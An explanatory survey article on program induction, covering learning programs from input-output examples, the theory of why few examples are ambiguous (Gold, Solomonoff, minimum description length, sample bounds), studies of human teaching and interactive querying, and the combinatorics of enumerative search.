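# Program induction: learning programs from input-output examples, and why it stayed on small problems

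## What it means to learn a program from examples

Program induction means inferring a computer program from examples of what it should do. A person supplies a few inputs with their outputs, and a machine looks for a rule, usually source code, that computes those outputs and also works on new inputs. Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1960s under several names, including inductive programming, inductive program synthesis and programming by example. Its best-known product is Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column of text after the user types an entry or two. For most of the field's history, the programs that machines found were short, such as a function that reverses a list or a routine that rearranges text. Early systems wrote them in general programming languages; many later ones, including Flash Fill, used small languages designed for one kind of task.

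### A worked case

Suppose a machine receives three facts about an unknown function f: f(4) = [2, 2], f(6) = [2, 3] and f(12) = [2, 2, 3]. Anyone who remembers school arithmetic will suspect that f breaks a number into its prime factors. A program for that takes a few lines of Python:

```
def f(n):
    out = []
    d = 2
    while n > 1:
        if n % d == 0:
            out.append(d)
            n = n // d
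        else:
            d = d + 1
    return out
```

Given 12, a program for prime factorisation divides by 2 twice, moves on to 3 when 2 no longer divides what is left, and stops at 1. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what can go wrong when learning a program from examples. The easiest program that agrees with the examples is a lookup table that returns [2, 2] for 4, [2, 3] for 6, and so on. It does no factorising, so it has no answer for inputs missing from the examples, such as 9 or 100.

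A subtler rival also fits. Divide out every 2, then append whatever remains, if more than 1 remains. This gives the right output for 4, 6 and 12, and also for 5, 8, 10 and 14. It fails on 9, for which it returns [9], and on 30, for which it returns [2, 15]. Somebody who tested it on a few convenient numbers could easily take it for the real thing. (Dong and colleagues include 30 in their own list of examples, which disposes of it.)

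### The problem stated formally

An unknown program p* has produced a set of visible examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x may be a number, a list or something more deeply nested, and each y is the output of p* for that x. The task is to return a program p such that p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every visible example. Dong and colleagues score a candidate by the share of visible examples it reproduces. A consistent program reproduces all of them, but it counts as a solution only if it also gives the right outputs on held-out inputs, which are unavailable during the search. Its code can differ from that of p*, since many different programs compute the same function.

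Consistency with the examples is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) put it in *RobustFill*, their study of text transformations for spreadsheets. Each of their test problems had ten input-output pairs. The system normally saw four and earned credit only if it got the other six exactly right. When Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, had a language model write Python programs for coloured-grid puzzles, about 9 per cent of the programs that fitted the examples gave a wrong output on the test input.

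Testing a learned program on held-out examples requires already knowing the correct outputs. Outside research, someone who uses program induction because they have no program usually knows only the few outputs they typed in, so they must check the program by reading it or looking over its results.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Program induction and ordinary supervised learning, in which a system fits a model to labelled data, both start from input-output pairs, but they differ in the amount of data, the kind of answer and the standard of success. *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World*, a 2015 review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes program induction as learning from few examples with a very large hypothesis space, meaning the set of all programs the system could return. A statistical model of house prices is good if its errors are small on average, but a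 sorting program is broken if it only gets most lists nearly right.

According to the article, learning from so little data is possible because the user and the system share background knowledge, in the form of functions and facts, before the first example. In *Deep Knowledge*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) similarly defines the field as inductive inference in symbolic languages that are nearly Turing-complete, which can express almost any computation. He concedes that not every system has the other features people associate with the field, such as recursion and readable answers.

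A different tradition starts from a logical specification, a formula that states the relation between input and output without saying how to compute it. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, specify the integer square root of n as the whole number z for which z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². Similarly, a sorted version of a list can be specified as a permutation of the list that is in order. To get a program, they try to prove that for every legal input a there is an output z that stands in the required relation to a. The proof has to be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find z.

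The bookkeeping is simple. Beside each goal in the proof stands an output expression, and whatever the proof substitutes for z in the goal it also substitutes in the expression. Say the goal is a number z that both a and b divide. A rule states that every nonzero integer divides 0. Applying the rule to a turns z into 0 on both sides, and what remains to prove is that a is a nonzero integer and that b divides 0. Once the goal has shrunk to "true", and the expression beside it uses only operations of the programming language, that expression is the program. It is correct for every legal input, and no held-out test is needed. (In 1978 this was a design on paper; Manna and Waldinger had not implemented it.)

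Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in their survey *Program Synthesis*, observe that the complete formal specification a user had to write was often as complicated as the program itself, which they say is why researchers turned to examples. They also list kinds of specification that fall between formal specifications and examples, such as the trace, a step-by-step record of what the program should do on one particular input. A trace provides more information than an input-output pair but takes the user more effort to supply.

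Since about 2020, most people who have had a machine write a program have described what they want in words. Dong and colleagues explain why learning from examples is a different problem. A request to "compute the prime factors of n" almost rules out a lookup table, and a language model has seen many such phrases next to the code that answers them. Given only pairs of numbers, the model has to work out what the function is before it can write it. Some researchers define the field more broadly. Schmid, Verbruggen and Niemann, in *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*, the report on a seminar held in late 2025, include prompts in ordinary language among the incomplete specifications that the field deals with. From here on, a task counts as program induction only if examples of behaviour specify the program.

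### A clash of words

Papers on this subject use the word "induction" in two opposite senses. In 2017 Devlin and colleagues distinguished neural program synthesis, in which a neural network writes out a program, from neural program induction, in which the network produces the output directly and any program exists only as a "latent" pattern inside it. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) uses the word similarly but adds the condition that an induction system trains a new network for each problem. In the literature on the ARC grid puzzles, induction means writing the program, and producing the output directly is called "transduction".

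| Work | Write a program, then run it | Give the output without writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | neural program synthesis | neural program induction |
| *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on a puzzle competition | program synthesis, or "induction" | transduction |
| Li and colleagues | induction | transduction |

The swap can mislead even a careful reader. Li and colleagues write that Devlin's group found induction superior, but the 2017 paper describes the same result as the *synthesis* model beating the *induction* model.

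Here, program induction refers to the whole subject. An explicit program is a solution written in source code that a person can read and a computer can run. An implicit program is a rule encoded in a neural network's weights or activations that produces outputs but no code. Direct prediction means producing the output for a new input without writing a program.

A system that writes explicit programs can run each one on the examples and discard those that fail. Devlin and colleagues point out that there is no way to measure an implicit program's consistency with the examples. But a search for explicit programs may find none that fit, while direct prediction always gives an answer. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two in a system that samples many programs, keeps those that fit the examples, and falls back on direct prediction when none does.

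### What people wanted from it

The most ambitious hope was a general theory of learning. A programming language can express any rule that a computer can follow, so a method for finding programs from data could in principle learn anything. Li and colleagues trace this vision of general artificial intelligence to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964 and, forty years later, to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, and note that all three had explicit code in mind.

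Cognitive scientists were interested in program induction as a way to model how people pick up a rule from two or three examples. Ute Schmid and Emanuel Kitzelmann used Igor2, a system that builds recursive functions from examples, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. From a solution for three discs, Igor2 inferred the rule for any number, as some people do. The match is suggestive, but according to the 2015 review, nobody had yet compared in detail what people and such systems learn from the same examples. Hernández-Orallo draws a looser parallel. Human working memory is small, so people build complicated ideas out of ones they already have, and he thinks machines that learn programs will have to do the same.

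Software companies had a simpler reason to be interested in program induction. Most computer users cannot program, so they edit spreadsheet cells one by one when a ten-line script could do the work. This is the main case in *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World*, since people who could never write the script can still type two examples of the result. This aim is more modest than Solomonoff's, but it is the one that led to a product.

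The last aim was an answer that people can inspect. Hernández-Orallo illustrates it with Spaun, a brain model of millions of artificial neurons that can perform several tasks, some of them on lists. It is hard to tell from the neurons whether Spaun solves the list problems by having captured what a list is or by a shortcut such as recognising the first and last elements. With a program, one can check by reading the code. He notes that symbolic languages make such inspection possible but do not ensure it. Indeed, some logic-based systems invent auxiliary definitions and name them automatically, and a hierarchy of such names can leave the user as puzzled as before.

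These aims sometimes conflict. Someone tidying a spreadsheet wants the column filled, and may never look at the program that filled it. Devlin and colleagues remark of Flash Fill that it makes no difference for this purpose whether there is an explicit program. But an explicit program matters a great deal for a theory of learning, or for an answer one can check.

### From Lisp to language models

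The first systems of the 1970s wrote programs in Lisp, a language whose basic data structure is the list. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw et al., 1975) described a program called EXAMPLE that inferred certain recursive functions from a single input-output pair. Phillip Summers's THESYS, developed at IBM, followed two years later.

Summers's THESYS, described in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*, derived programs from examples through a series of transformations, with very little guessing. Consider a function that puts each element of a list into its own brackets, so that (A) becomes ((A)) and (A B) becomes ((A) (B)). The method first finds the computation that builds each example's output from its input. It then finds the tests that decide which computation applies, which in this case only need to check whether the list has run out. Next, it compares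 the computations and finds that the one for two elements is "bracket the first element, then do the one-element computation on the rest". This is a recurrence relation, a rule that defines each case by means of the one before. Summers proved that certain recurrences are equivalent to certain patterns of recursive program, so the method can go from this recurrence to a program that handles lists of any length. The method works only when the shape of the outputs reveals the recursion, and for a great many functions it does not.

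The next wave of research came from logic programming. Ehud Shapiro published a system for inferring theories from facts in 1981, and Stephen Muggleton named the field inductive logic programming in 1991. In this approach, the examples, the background knowledge and the learned program are all statements in the same logical language. In an example from the 2015 review, a system uses a few of a user's contacts and facts about who is married to whom to learn that anyone married to a family member also belongs in her circle. Because the rule has the same form as the facts, the system can add it to its background knowledge and use it to learn the next rule.

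The label "inductive programming" came into use in the late 1980s for both the Lisp and the logic work. According to Schmid's history, methods that generalised over the structure of the examples, as THESYS did, were joined by methods that generate candidate programs and test them. Workshops on the subject began in 2005. Flash Fill reached the public with Excel 2013, neural networks became common over the next few years, and most current work relies on prompting large language models.

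### When a problem is a toy

Both critics and practitioners have said that program induction solves toy problems. That criticism is useful only if it can be checked, so here a toy problem means a task with a short target program, clean examples and a language that someone fitted to the task by hand. In doubtful cases, it also helps to consider where the task came from and whether anyone uses the learned program.

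The difficulty of finding a program depends mainly on its length. Hernández-Orallo estimates that finding a program h with background knowledge B takes work on the order of (|h|·|B|)^|h|, where the bars denote size, so the program's length is the exponent. He concludes that each step of learning is feasible only if it infers something small from little data.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In Devlin and colleagues' system, the program that turns "john Smith" into "Smith, John" has four pieces: the last word, a comma, a space, and the first word with a capital. It is short because the system's domain-specific language, a small language for one kind of task, has operations for picking out the nth word and for changing case. Without them, the program would be several times as long. By choosing these operations, the language's designers solve part of the problem.

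Noise in the examples can affect some methods much more than others. On clean spreadsheet examples, the hand-built method behind Flash Fill and the neural system of Devlin and colleagues did about equally well. With typing errors in the examples, the neural system still solved 80 per cent of the tasks, while the hand-built method solved 6 per cent.

The marks need not agree with each other, as two of the cases above show:

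| Mark | Prime factorisation | Spreadsheet test of Devlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of target program | about ten lines | a few joined text operations; training programs had at most ten |
| Designer of the language | none for this task: general-purpose Python | the researchers, for text transformations |
| Source of the tasks | researchers' illustration | 205 tasks from real Excel sheets; training tasks were random samples from the language |
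| Noise | none | none in the main test, simulated typing errors in another |
| Use of the answer | none, the function is well known | fills in a user's column |

Prime factorisation is short and clean, but nobody designed the language specifically for it. The spreadsheet tasks are also short, and their language was designed for them, but they are real tasks whose results people want. Flash Fill's problems are therefore small but still commercially valuable.

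### Opinion at the end of 2025

Researchers in the field met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, from 30 November to 5 December 2025. It was the seventh meeting in a series that began in 2013. Schmid and colleagues report "a general agreement" that inductive programming is not solved, despite generative models' progress in writing code. They say the main challenge is to combine these models with other methods so that the resulting programs are reliable and comprehensible.

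In an apparent contradiction, the same report's working group on benchmarks judged many of the classic tests, including those on lists, strings and ARC's grids, to be "effectively saturated". Models solve them either because they have learned strong expectations about what programs look like, or because they use a lot of computation to try, run and revise candidates. The group concluded that getting the right output on a fixed set of such tasks is no longer a good measure of progress.

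The two judgements are compatible because they use "solved" in different senses. By the criteria above, most of the saturated tests are toys or close to it. The participants still wanted to meet the older aims of producing programs that people can read and can trust on new inputs. Their field would lose its reason for existing if the problem were solved, and their evidence was partly anecdotal. Kitzelmann reported that ChatGPT 5.1 still struggled to swap two elements of a list at given positions when it could use only the basic list constructors and integers, without library functions. This was one task and one model, which has since been superseded. Félix Martí Pérez had compared language models with an older search-based system on a curated set of tasks, and found the models more flexible, but biased towards Python over Haskell and weak on unfamiliar patterns of logic. Half a year later,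 with newer models to test, Dong and colleagues still described writing programs from input-output behaviour as "largely unsolved".

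## Why a few examples never settle which program is meant

Two wrong programs fitted the three facts about prime factorisation, and infinitely many more can be built from any program p that reproduces the examples. If 35 is not among the example inputs, the program "if the input is 35, return [1]; otherwise run p" also reproduces every example. The same construction works for any other input outside the examples and any output, so infinitely many programs fit, and they compute different functions. The further fact f(35) = [5, 7] would eliminate this one and leave infinitely many others. Researchers use the term "version space" for the set of programs that still fit. Unless someone has restricted this set in advance, no finite number of examples shrinks it to a single function.

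The examples cannot rank the programs that fit them, since all of those programs fit equally well. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) name two things a learner needs besides the data: a prior, which weights programs before any example arrives, and a distribution over inputs, which determines where a wrong answer would matter. For someone whose column contains no number above 8, the rival program that only divides out 2s is as good as the intended one.

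### Gold's identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. According to Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, Gold had introduced the idea in 1964, and it was a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s. In Gold's model, a teacher picks a language (a set of strings) from a known class and presents information about it, one item at a time, forever. The learner guesses after each item. It identifies the language in the limit if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then sticks to a right one, even if it doesn't know when it has done so.

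A learner can list the candidate programs in some order and always guess the first one that agrees with every example so far. If the right program is 500th, at most 499 wrong ones come before it, and each of those gives a wrong output on some input. The teacher eventually shows that input, and the learner moves on. The order of the list is a crude prior. The learner can't tell when it has reached the right program, because the 500th program fits the examples seen so far just as well as the 499th did before an example ruled it out.

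Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, such as all strings of the letter a, if the teacher shows only strings that belong to the language. The teacher can show "a" repeatedly until the learner guesses the language containing just that string, which it must eventually do if it can learn every finite language. The teacher then adds "aa" until the learner guesses the language of those two strings, and so on. Continued forever, this lists the whole infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on it. The learner never sees a counterexample, an item that would show a guess to be too broad. Johnson (2004) describes how this theorem entered the debate over whether children are born with knowledge of language, and notes that views differ on what it shows.

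Even with counterexamples, the listing method must run each candidate to check it, so every candidate has to halt, and no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always halt. Gold showed that no other method can identify every decidable language either, even when the teacher labels each string as in or out of the language. A smaller programming language in which every program halts avoids the problem, but it leaves some programs out.

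None of this establishes how many examples are enough. A user who types three examples wants a good answer right away, so the learner needs a finer preference among programs than their order in a list.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models of prediction, with few rigorous results. One of them bases the prior on the lengths of programs. To derive it, take a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of bits. Choose the code so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. Then type bits at random by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The prior probability of an output x is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x:

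M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Because no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. The learner discards every program that contradicts the examples and compares the weights of the rest. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 30 bits longer than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. The variant "if the input is 35, return [1]" needs extra bits to state the exception, so it weighs less than the program it modifies. There are infinitely many such variants, but their total weight is limited.

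This prior comes with a strong guarantee. If a 100-bit program generates a sequence, M of the sequence never falls below 2^−100, however long the sequence grows, because that program alone contributes that much. M of the sequence is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each symbol as it came. The predictor's total surprise, which is the sum of −log₂ of those probabilities, is therefore at most 100 bits. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives from this that, for any computable sequence, the predicted probability of the true next symbol tends to 1.

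No computer can calculate M. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs print something beginning with x, and because of Turing's halting problem, no algorithm can always tell a program that will run silently forever from one that is merely slow. A computer can instead run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight once its output begins with x. The running total climbs towards M(x), but no one ever knows how far it still has to go. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that predictions are harder to approximate than the prior, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals and may rise or fall as both climb. Practical versions limit running time as well as length; Levin search is the classic example.

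A program's length also depends on the machine it is written for. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator between them. This hardly matters over a long sequence, but three examples may contain fewer bits than the translator, and then the choice of machine decides which program is shortest. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, goes further and argues that there is no universal prior. In his view a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and he generalises an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that Solomonoff's attempt to escape this fails. The basic idea is that for any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence whose next term is always the one the predictor rates less likely. Program induction can still work without a universal prior, since a spreadsheet tool does not need assumptions that suit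 every possible world.

### Description length

Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length turns the same preference into a rule that a computer can apply. It selects the program that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the length of the data given the program. This follows from Solomonoff's weighting. By Bayes's rule, the weight of a program p of length ℓ(p) after the examples is 2^−ℓ(p) times the probability that p gives to the data. The negative base-2 logarithm of this weight is ℓ(p) plus the number of bits needed to encode the data given p, so the program with the greatest weight has the shortest total description. Solomonoff's predictor averages over all programs, whereas Rissanen's rule picks one and uses a code that people have chosen and can compute with.

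A learner that prefers the shortest description of the data can tolerate noise. If two rows out of a hundred contain typing errors, a short rule plus a list of the two exceptions is shorter than a list of all hundred answers.

Choosing the shortest description can also pick the wrong program when there are few examples. Counting characters as a rough stand-in for bits, a Python function that looks up the answers for 4, 6 and 12 in a table takes about 50 characters. The factorisation program printed in the first section takes about 170, and a recursive version squeezed into one line takes about 70. After three examples, the lookup table is therefore the shortest. Each further example adds about nine characters to the table, while the factorisation programs stay the same length, so the one-line version becomes shorter than the table at about the sixth example. In a language with a built-in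 operation for prime factors, the factorisation program would already be shorter after three examples.

### How many random examples it would take

Because a lookup table can fit any examples by storing them, a learner needs more data than its answer could store. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani make this precise in a textbook chapter called *Occam's Razor*, proving that a learner whose answers stay sufficiently shorter than the data will predict well. The idea goes back to Anselm Blumer and colleagues, who showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method for finding nearly the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is also an efficient method of learning.

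For a finite set H of possible programs, the number m of random examples that suffices is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate on new inputs and δ the tolerated chance of ending up with a worse program. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, credits this form to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper and proves it in a few lines. Call a program bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad program survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad programs, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

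Now let H be all programs of up to 100 bits, or about a dozen bytes. There are about 2^101 of them, so ln|H| is about 70. With ε = 0.1 (an error in one case out of ten) and δ = 0.05, the sum is 70 + 3, and dividing by 0.1 gives 730 examples. For one error in a hundred, the figure is 7,300. Devlin and colleagues gave their system four examples, which is too few for the formula to guarantee anything.

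The formula gives every program equal weight, and a prior improves on it. Chan and Cotterell prove a version that replaces ln|H| with ln(1/p⁰(f)), where p⁰(f) is the prior probability of the program the learner returns. Their proof divides the allowed probability of failure among the programs in proportion to their prior probabilities.

| What the learner assumes beforehand | Random examples needed (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) |
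|---|---|
| The program has at most 100 bits | about 730 |
| The program has at most 50 bits | about 380 |
| The program has at most 20 bits | about 180 |
| A prior that gives the returned program 1 chance in 1,000 | about 100 |
| Only one program is possible, and it needs checking | about 30 |

Each bit that a better language takes off the length of the program reduces the number of random examples needed by about seven. A prior fitted to the domain therefore matters more than a few extra rows of data. An operation such as "the last word" may shorten the program by dozens of bits, which is equivalent to adding hundreds of examples, more than any user would type. But if the language cannot express the intended program, no amount of data is enough to find it.

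The guarantee for short programs doesn't mean that they are more likely to be true. As Cosma Shalizi points out in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the proof uses only the fact that few programs are short, so someone who decided in advance to consider only a small collection of long, baroque programs would get the same guarantee. Whoever picks the collection therefore has to justify it. For spreadsheet work, a small set of text operations is a good choice because people want those transformations.

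No prior can reduce the number of random examples needed below the 30 in the table's last row, because it takes that many to catch a program that fails one time in ten. Users get by with fewer because their examples are not random, and a well-chosen example can eliminate a huge number of programs at once. Identifying one program among 2^101 takes 101 bits of information, and an output that is a list of eight numbers between 0 and 100 can carry up to 53. In principle, then, two or three examples could replace 730, but only if the person supplying them knows which ones to choose.

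### What people give when asked to teach

Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, tested whether people choose such examples unprompted, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They recruited 39 people by e-mail, 14 without a background in computer science and 25 with one. Each participant read descriptions of six list concepts and typed up to ten input-output examples for each, using numbers from 0 to 100. The researchers asked participants to give as few examples as they thought necessary to teach a computer, with the most informative first. Participants did not see what a system had learned and could not correct it.

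The researchers gave each set of examples to five systems. Popper, Metagol and Aleph learn logic programs. HL (Hacker-Like) is a search system designed to model human learning. The fifth was the small, 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a language model for code, which could revise its program up to three times if the program failed on the examples. The researchers tested each learned program on 2,000 unseen cases, with a baseline of 50 per cent, and counted only the best system's result for each set of examples. For comparison, a postgraduate researcher who knew how the systems worked also wrote a set of examples. At least one system learned each concept perfectly from that set.

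| Concept | No computer science (14 people) | Computer science (25 people) | Expert's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last element of a list | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| Length of a list | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Append a number to a list | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Largest element | 96% | 79% | 100% |
| Drop the first k elements | 92% | 66% | 100% |
| Is the list sorted? | 85% | 74% | 100% |

The averages overstate how well the systems would work for a typical user. Most sets of examples led to scores of either 100 or 50 per cent, so a mean of 79 per cent suggests that roughly six people in ten taught the concept and the others taught nothing useful. Using the best score from five systems also inflates the averages, because someone without the right program could not tell which system had done best. The computer scientists scored lower on four concepts, but no difference between the groups was statistically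 significant.

Some participants made mistakes. Several taught a different concept, such as keeping the first k elements instead of dropping them. When Hocquette and colleagues removed the erroneous examples, the first group's score for dropping elements rose to 99 per cent and the second group's score for appending to 100. Most other scores hardly moved. The larger trouble was that people chose short lists and small numbers, which fit too many rules at once. One participant illustrated "sorted" with four lists:

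- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] is sorted
- [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] is sorted
- [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] is not
- [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] is not

A system given one participant's lists concluded that a list is sorted if its second element is at least as large as its first. Another participant's lists led to the rule that a sorted list starts with a number below 2.

The expert gave fewer examples than the participants. To teach "largest element", participants typed between six and seven examples on average, while the expert typed three, with lists of 0, 12 and 14 elements. A single list of six elements was enough to teach "last element". "Return the sixth element" also fits that list, but it is longer than "return the last", so a system that prefers short programs picks the right one. A participant who gave two lists of four elements got "return the fourth element", which was short enough for the system to choose. The expert had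 chosen examples to suit the systems' prior, which a lay user doesn't know exists.

Hocquette and colleagues also compared people with chance, using random lists of two kinds, one with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 100 and one with lengths similar to the participants' own. With two examples, both groups did significantly worse than the evenly spread lists, and the computer scientists also did worse than the lists of similar length. With all ten, the computer scientists still did worse than the lists of similar length. The other comparisons, including all those at three examples, showed no significant difference. The claim that people do no better than chance is therefore well supported, but the claim that they do worse holds mainly for the first couple of examples.

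The study is small, a single expert wrote its comparison set, and its only language model was a modest one from 2024. A person shown the four lists above would guess "sorted", and a much stronger model might too, because its training data would include many functions that test for sorting and few that only compare two elements. That would help more with familiar concepts than with a rule specific to one user's work.

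The researchers suggest training systems on examples that people wrote. Something close to this has been done for regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), annotators wrote a set of examples for each of 440 expressions, as if explaining the expression to another person. Other annotators checked some of the sets by guessing the expression from the examples. The team used 400 of the sets for training.

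### Letting the system ask

Hocquette and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment left out conversation. A system that can run its candidate programs can find an input on which they disagree and ask the user for the correct output. Given the sorting examples above, it might ask about [1, 2, 9, 4], and one answer would eliminate the wrong rule.

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast and Reliable Program Synthesis via User Interaction* (2023), used one such question to speed up the search. Their system alters the user's input in various ways and asks for the output of the variant that it estimates would rule out the most of the search. On 30 tasks involving tables and nested data, a single answer made the search 6 times faster on average. In most of their tasks, the initial examples already came close to determining the program.

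Chan and Cotterell, writing in November 2026, aimed at the ambiguity itself and used a language model as the prior. This choice has a theoretical cousin in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), which treats such models as workable stand-ins for the ideal predictor. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm has five steps:

1. Ask the model for 64 programs that fit the examples so far, drop any that turn out not to fit, and give the rest equal weight. (Behaviour that the model thinks likely turns up in more of the 64, so it still starts out with more weight in total.)
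2. Run them all on 64 test inputs and group together those with identical outputs. (No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function, so agreement on these inputs has to serve.)
3. Find the test input whose answer is expected to tell the most, which is the one on which the weighted programs are most divided.
4. Ask for the correct output, and set the weight of every program that got it wrong to zero.
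5. Stop when one group has more than half of the total weight, and return a program from it. Otherwise ask again. If few programs still carry weight, draw fresh ones from the model, which has now seen the new answers. Weight each one that fits by the probability the model would have given it before the first question, divided by the probability it gives it now, which keeps the original prior in force.

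If each answer is guaranteed to carry at least γ bits of information, the algorithm provably needs at most ⌊(1/γ)·log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1 questions, where p is the prior weight of the group containing the right program. With a weight of 1 in 1,000 and one bit per answer, that is at most nine questions, compared with about 100 random examples for the same prior. The proof assumes that no wrong group both starts out heavier than the right one and agrees with every answer. If one does, the algorithm returns a wrong group.

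They tested it on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions between 2 and 74 lines long, with names that reveal nothing. Their comparison was an agent, the same language model choosing its own questions and deciding when to stop. Both could see at most 30 examples. With one example to start from, the results were:

| Model | Correct: agent | Correct: algorithm | Examples seen: agent | Examples seen: algorithm |
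|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13% | 17% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 13% | 21% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 33% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6% | 24% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 17% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

Olmo3-7B gained the most accuracy, 22 percentage points, when it started from ten examples. Qwen2.5-32B had the best score, 41.5 per cent, also with ten. Ministral-8B did worse with the algorithm in both settings.

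Asking questions helped, but choosing them carefully hardly affected accuracy. For every model, random questions from the same test inputs gave results within six points of the carefully selected ones and needed about one more example. The errors came mainly from the prior. Depending on the model, 13 to 49 per cent of runs ended with no program that fitted the answers, and 34 to 63 per cent settled on a wrong one. The models assigned far too much probability to their first guesses, so the algorithm often stopped after two or three examples. Sampling more programs raised accuracy, which was still rising at 256 samples. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones should propose the right program more often.

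The hidden function also answered every question correctly, but people make mistakes. One computer scientist in Hocquette and colleagues' study gave 59 as the largest element of a list that contained 68. Under Chan and Cotterell's rule for contradicted programs, one such mistake would set the intended program's weight to zero.

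## How programs are searched for, and why the search grows out of reach

A prior ranks programs, but researchers still need a way to find them. Chan and Cotterell could get candidates from a language model. For most of the field's history, researchers had only a grammar (the rules that determine which expressions a language allows) and a computer that could try a great many of those expressions.

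### Building up from small pieces

Suppose a language has three terminals, or smallest expressions (x, y and 1), and two operators (+ and ×), and the examples are f(2, 3) = 10 and f(4, 1) = 20. Bottom-up enumeration tests the terminals, then joins expressions it already has into larger ones until one fits both examples.

The method becomes practical because it records each expression's outputs on the example inputs and keeps only expressions whose outputs are new. Here x gives (2, 4), y gives (3, 1) and 1 gives (1, 1). The language has 18 expressions with one operator, but only nine give new outputs. For example, x + y and y + x both give (5, 5), and x × 1 gives the same as x. With two operators the language has 216 expressions, but the search builds only 108 because it combines only the expressions it kept. Of these, 28 give new outputs, including x × (x + y), which gives (10, 20). If the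 answer had needed a third operator, the search would have built 498 expressions at that size instead of 3,240.

Researchers call two expressions observationally equivalent if they give the same outputs on the example inputs, even if they differ on other inputs. With only the example f(2, 3), the expressions x + x, x × x and y + 1 all give 4, so the search keeps one of the three. On the input (4, 1) they give 8, 16 and 2, so a new example can force the search to rebuild its collection of expressions. Dropping an equivalent expression is still safe for the current examples, because any larger program that contains it would produce the same outputs with the kept expression in its place.

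According to MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 3*, Albarghouthi, Gulwani and Kincaid published this algorithm in 2013, and Udupa and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same one a few months later. When the algorithm drops an expression, it also avoids building all the larger programs that would have contained it. It reaches small programs before large ones, so it favors short programs automatically. It can also use an operation without access to its source code. For example, it needs no rule that sorting a list twice is pointless. It finds that sort(sort(list)) and sort(list) give the same outputs, and drops the longer one.

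### Counting the trees

An expression with n binary operators is a tree with n joints and n + 1 leaves. The number of tree shapes is the nth Catalan number, which runs 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, 132, 429. Each joint can hold any operator and each leaf any terminal. A language with 5 operators and 3 terminals therefore has

Cₙ · 5ⁿ · 3ⁿ⁺¹

expressions with n operators, where Cₙ is the Catalan number.

| Operators used in the expression | Tree shapes | Language with 5 operators | Language with 10 operators |
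|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 5 | 50,625 | 405,000 |
| 5 | 42 | 96 million | 3.1 billion |
| 7 | 429 | 220 billion | 28 trillion |
| 10 | 16,796 | 29 quadrillion | 30 quintillion |

Doubling the number of operators in the language multiplies the count in the seven-operator row by 2⁷, or 128. A computer that tests a million expressions a second would need two and a half days for that row in the smaller language and almost eleven months in the larger one. Even the school formula for solving a quadratic equation has seven binary operators, plus a square root and a change of sign.

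Discarding equivalent expressions makes these numbers much smaller, but they still grow. According to the MIT lecture, the simple algorithm is limited in practice to "a handful of terms", even with aggressive pruning. It handles constants particularly poorly. If the language's only number is 1, the search has to build 37 out of additions and multiplications. Adding the numbers from 2 to 100 as terminals avoids this, but multiplies the count of seven-operator expressions by about 1.8 trillion.

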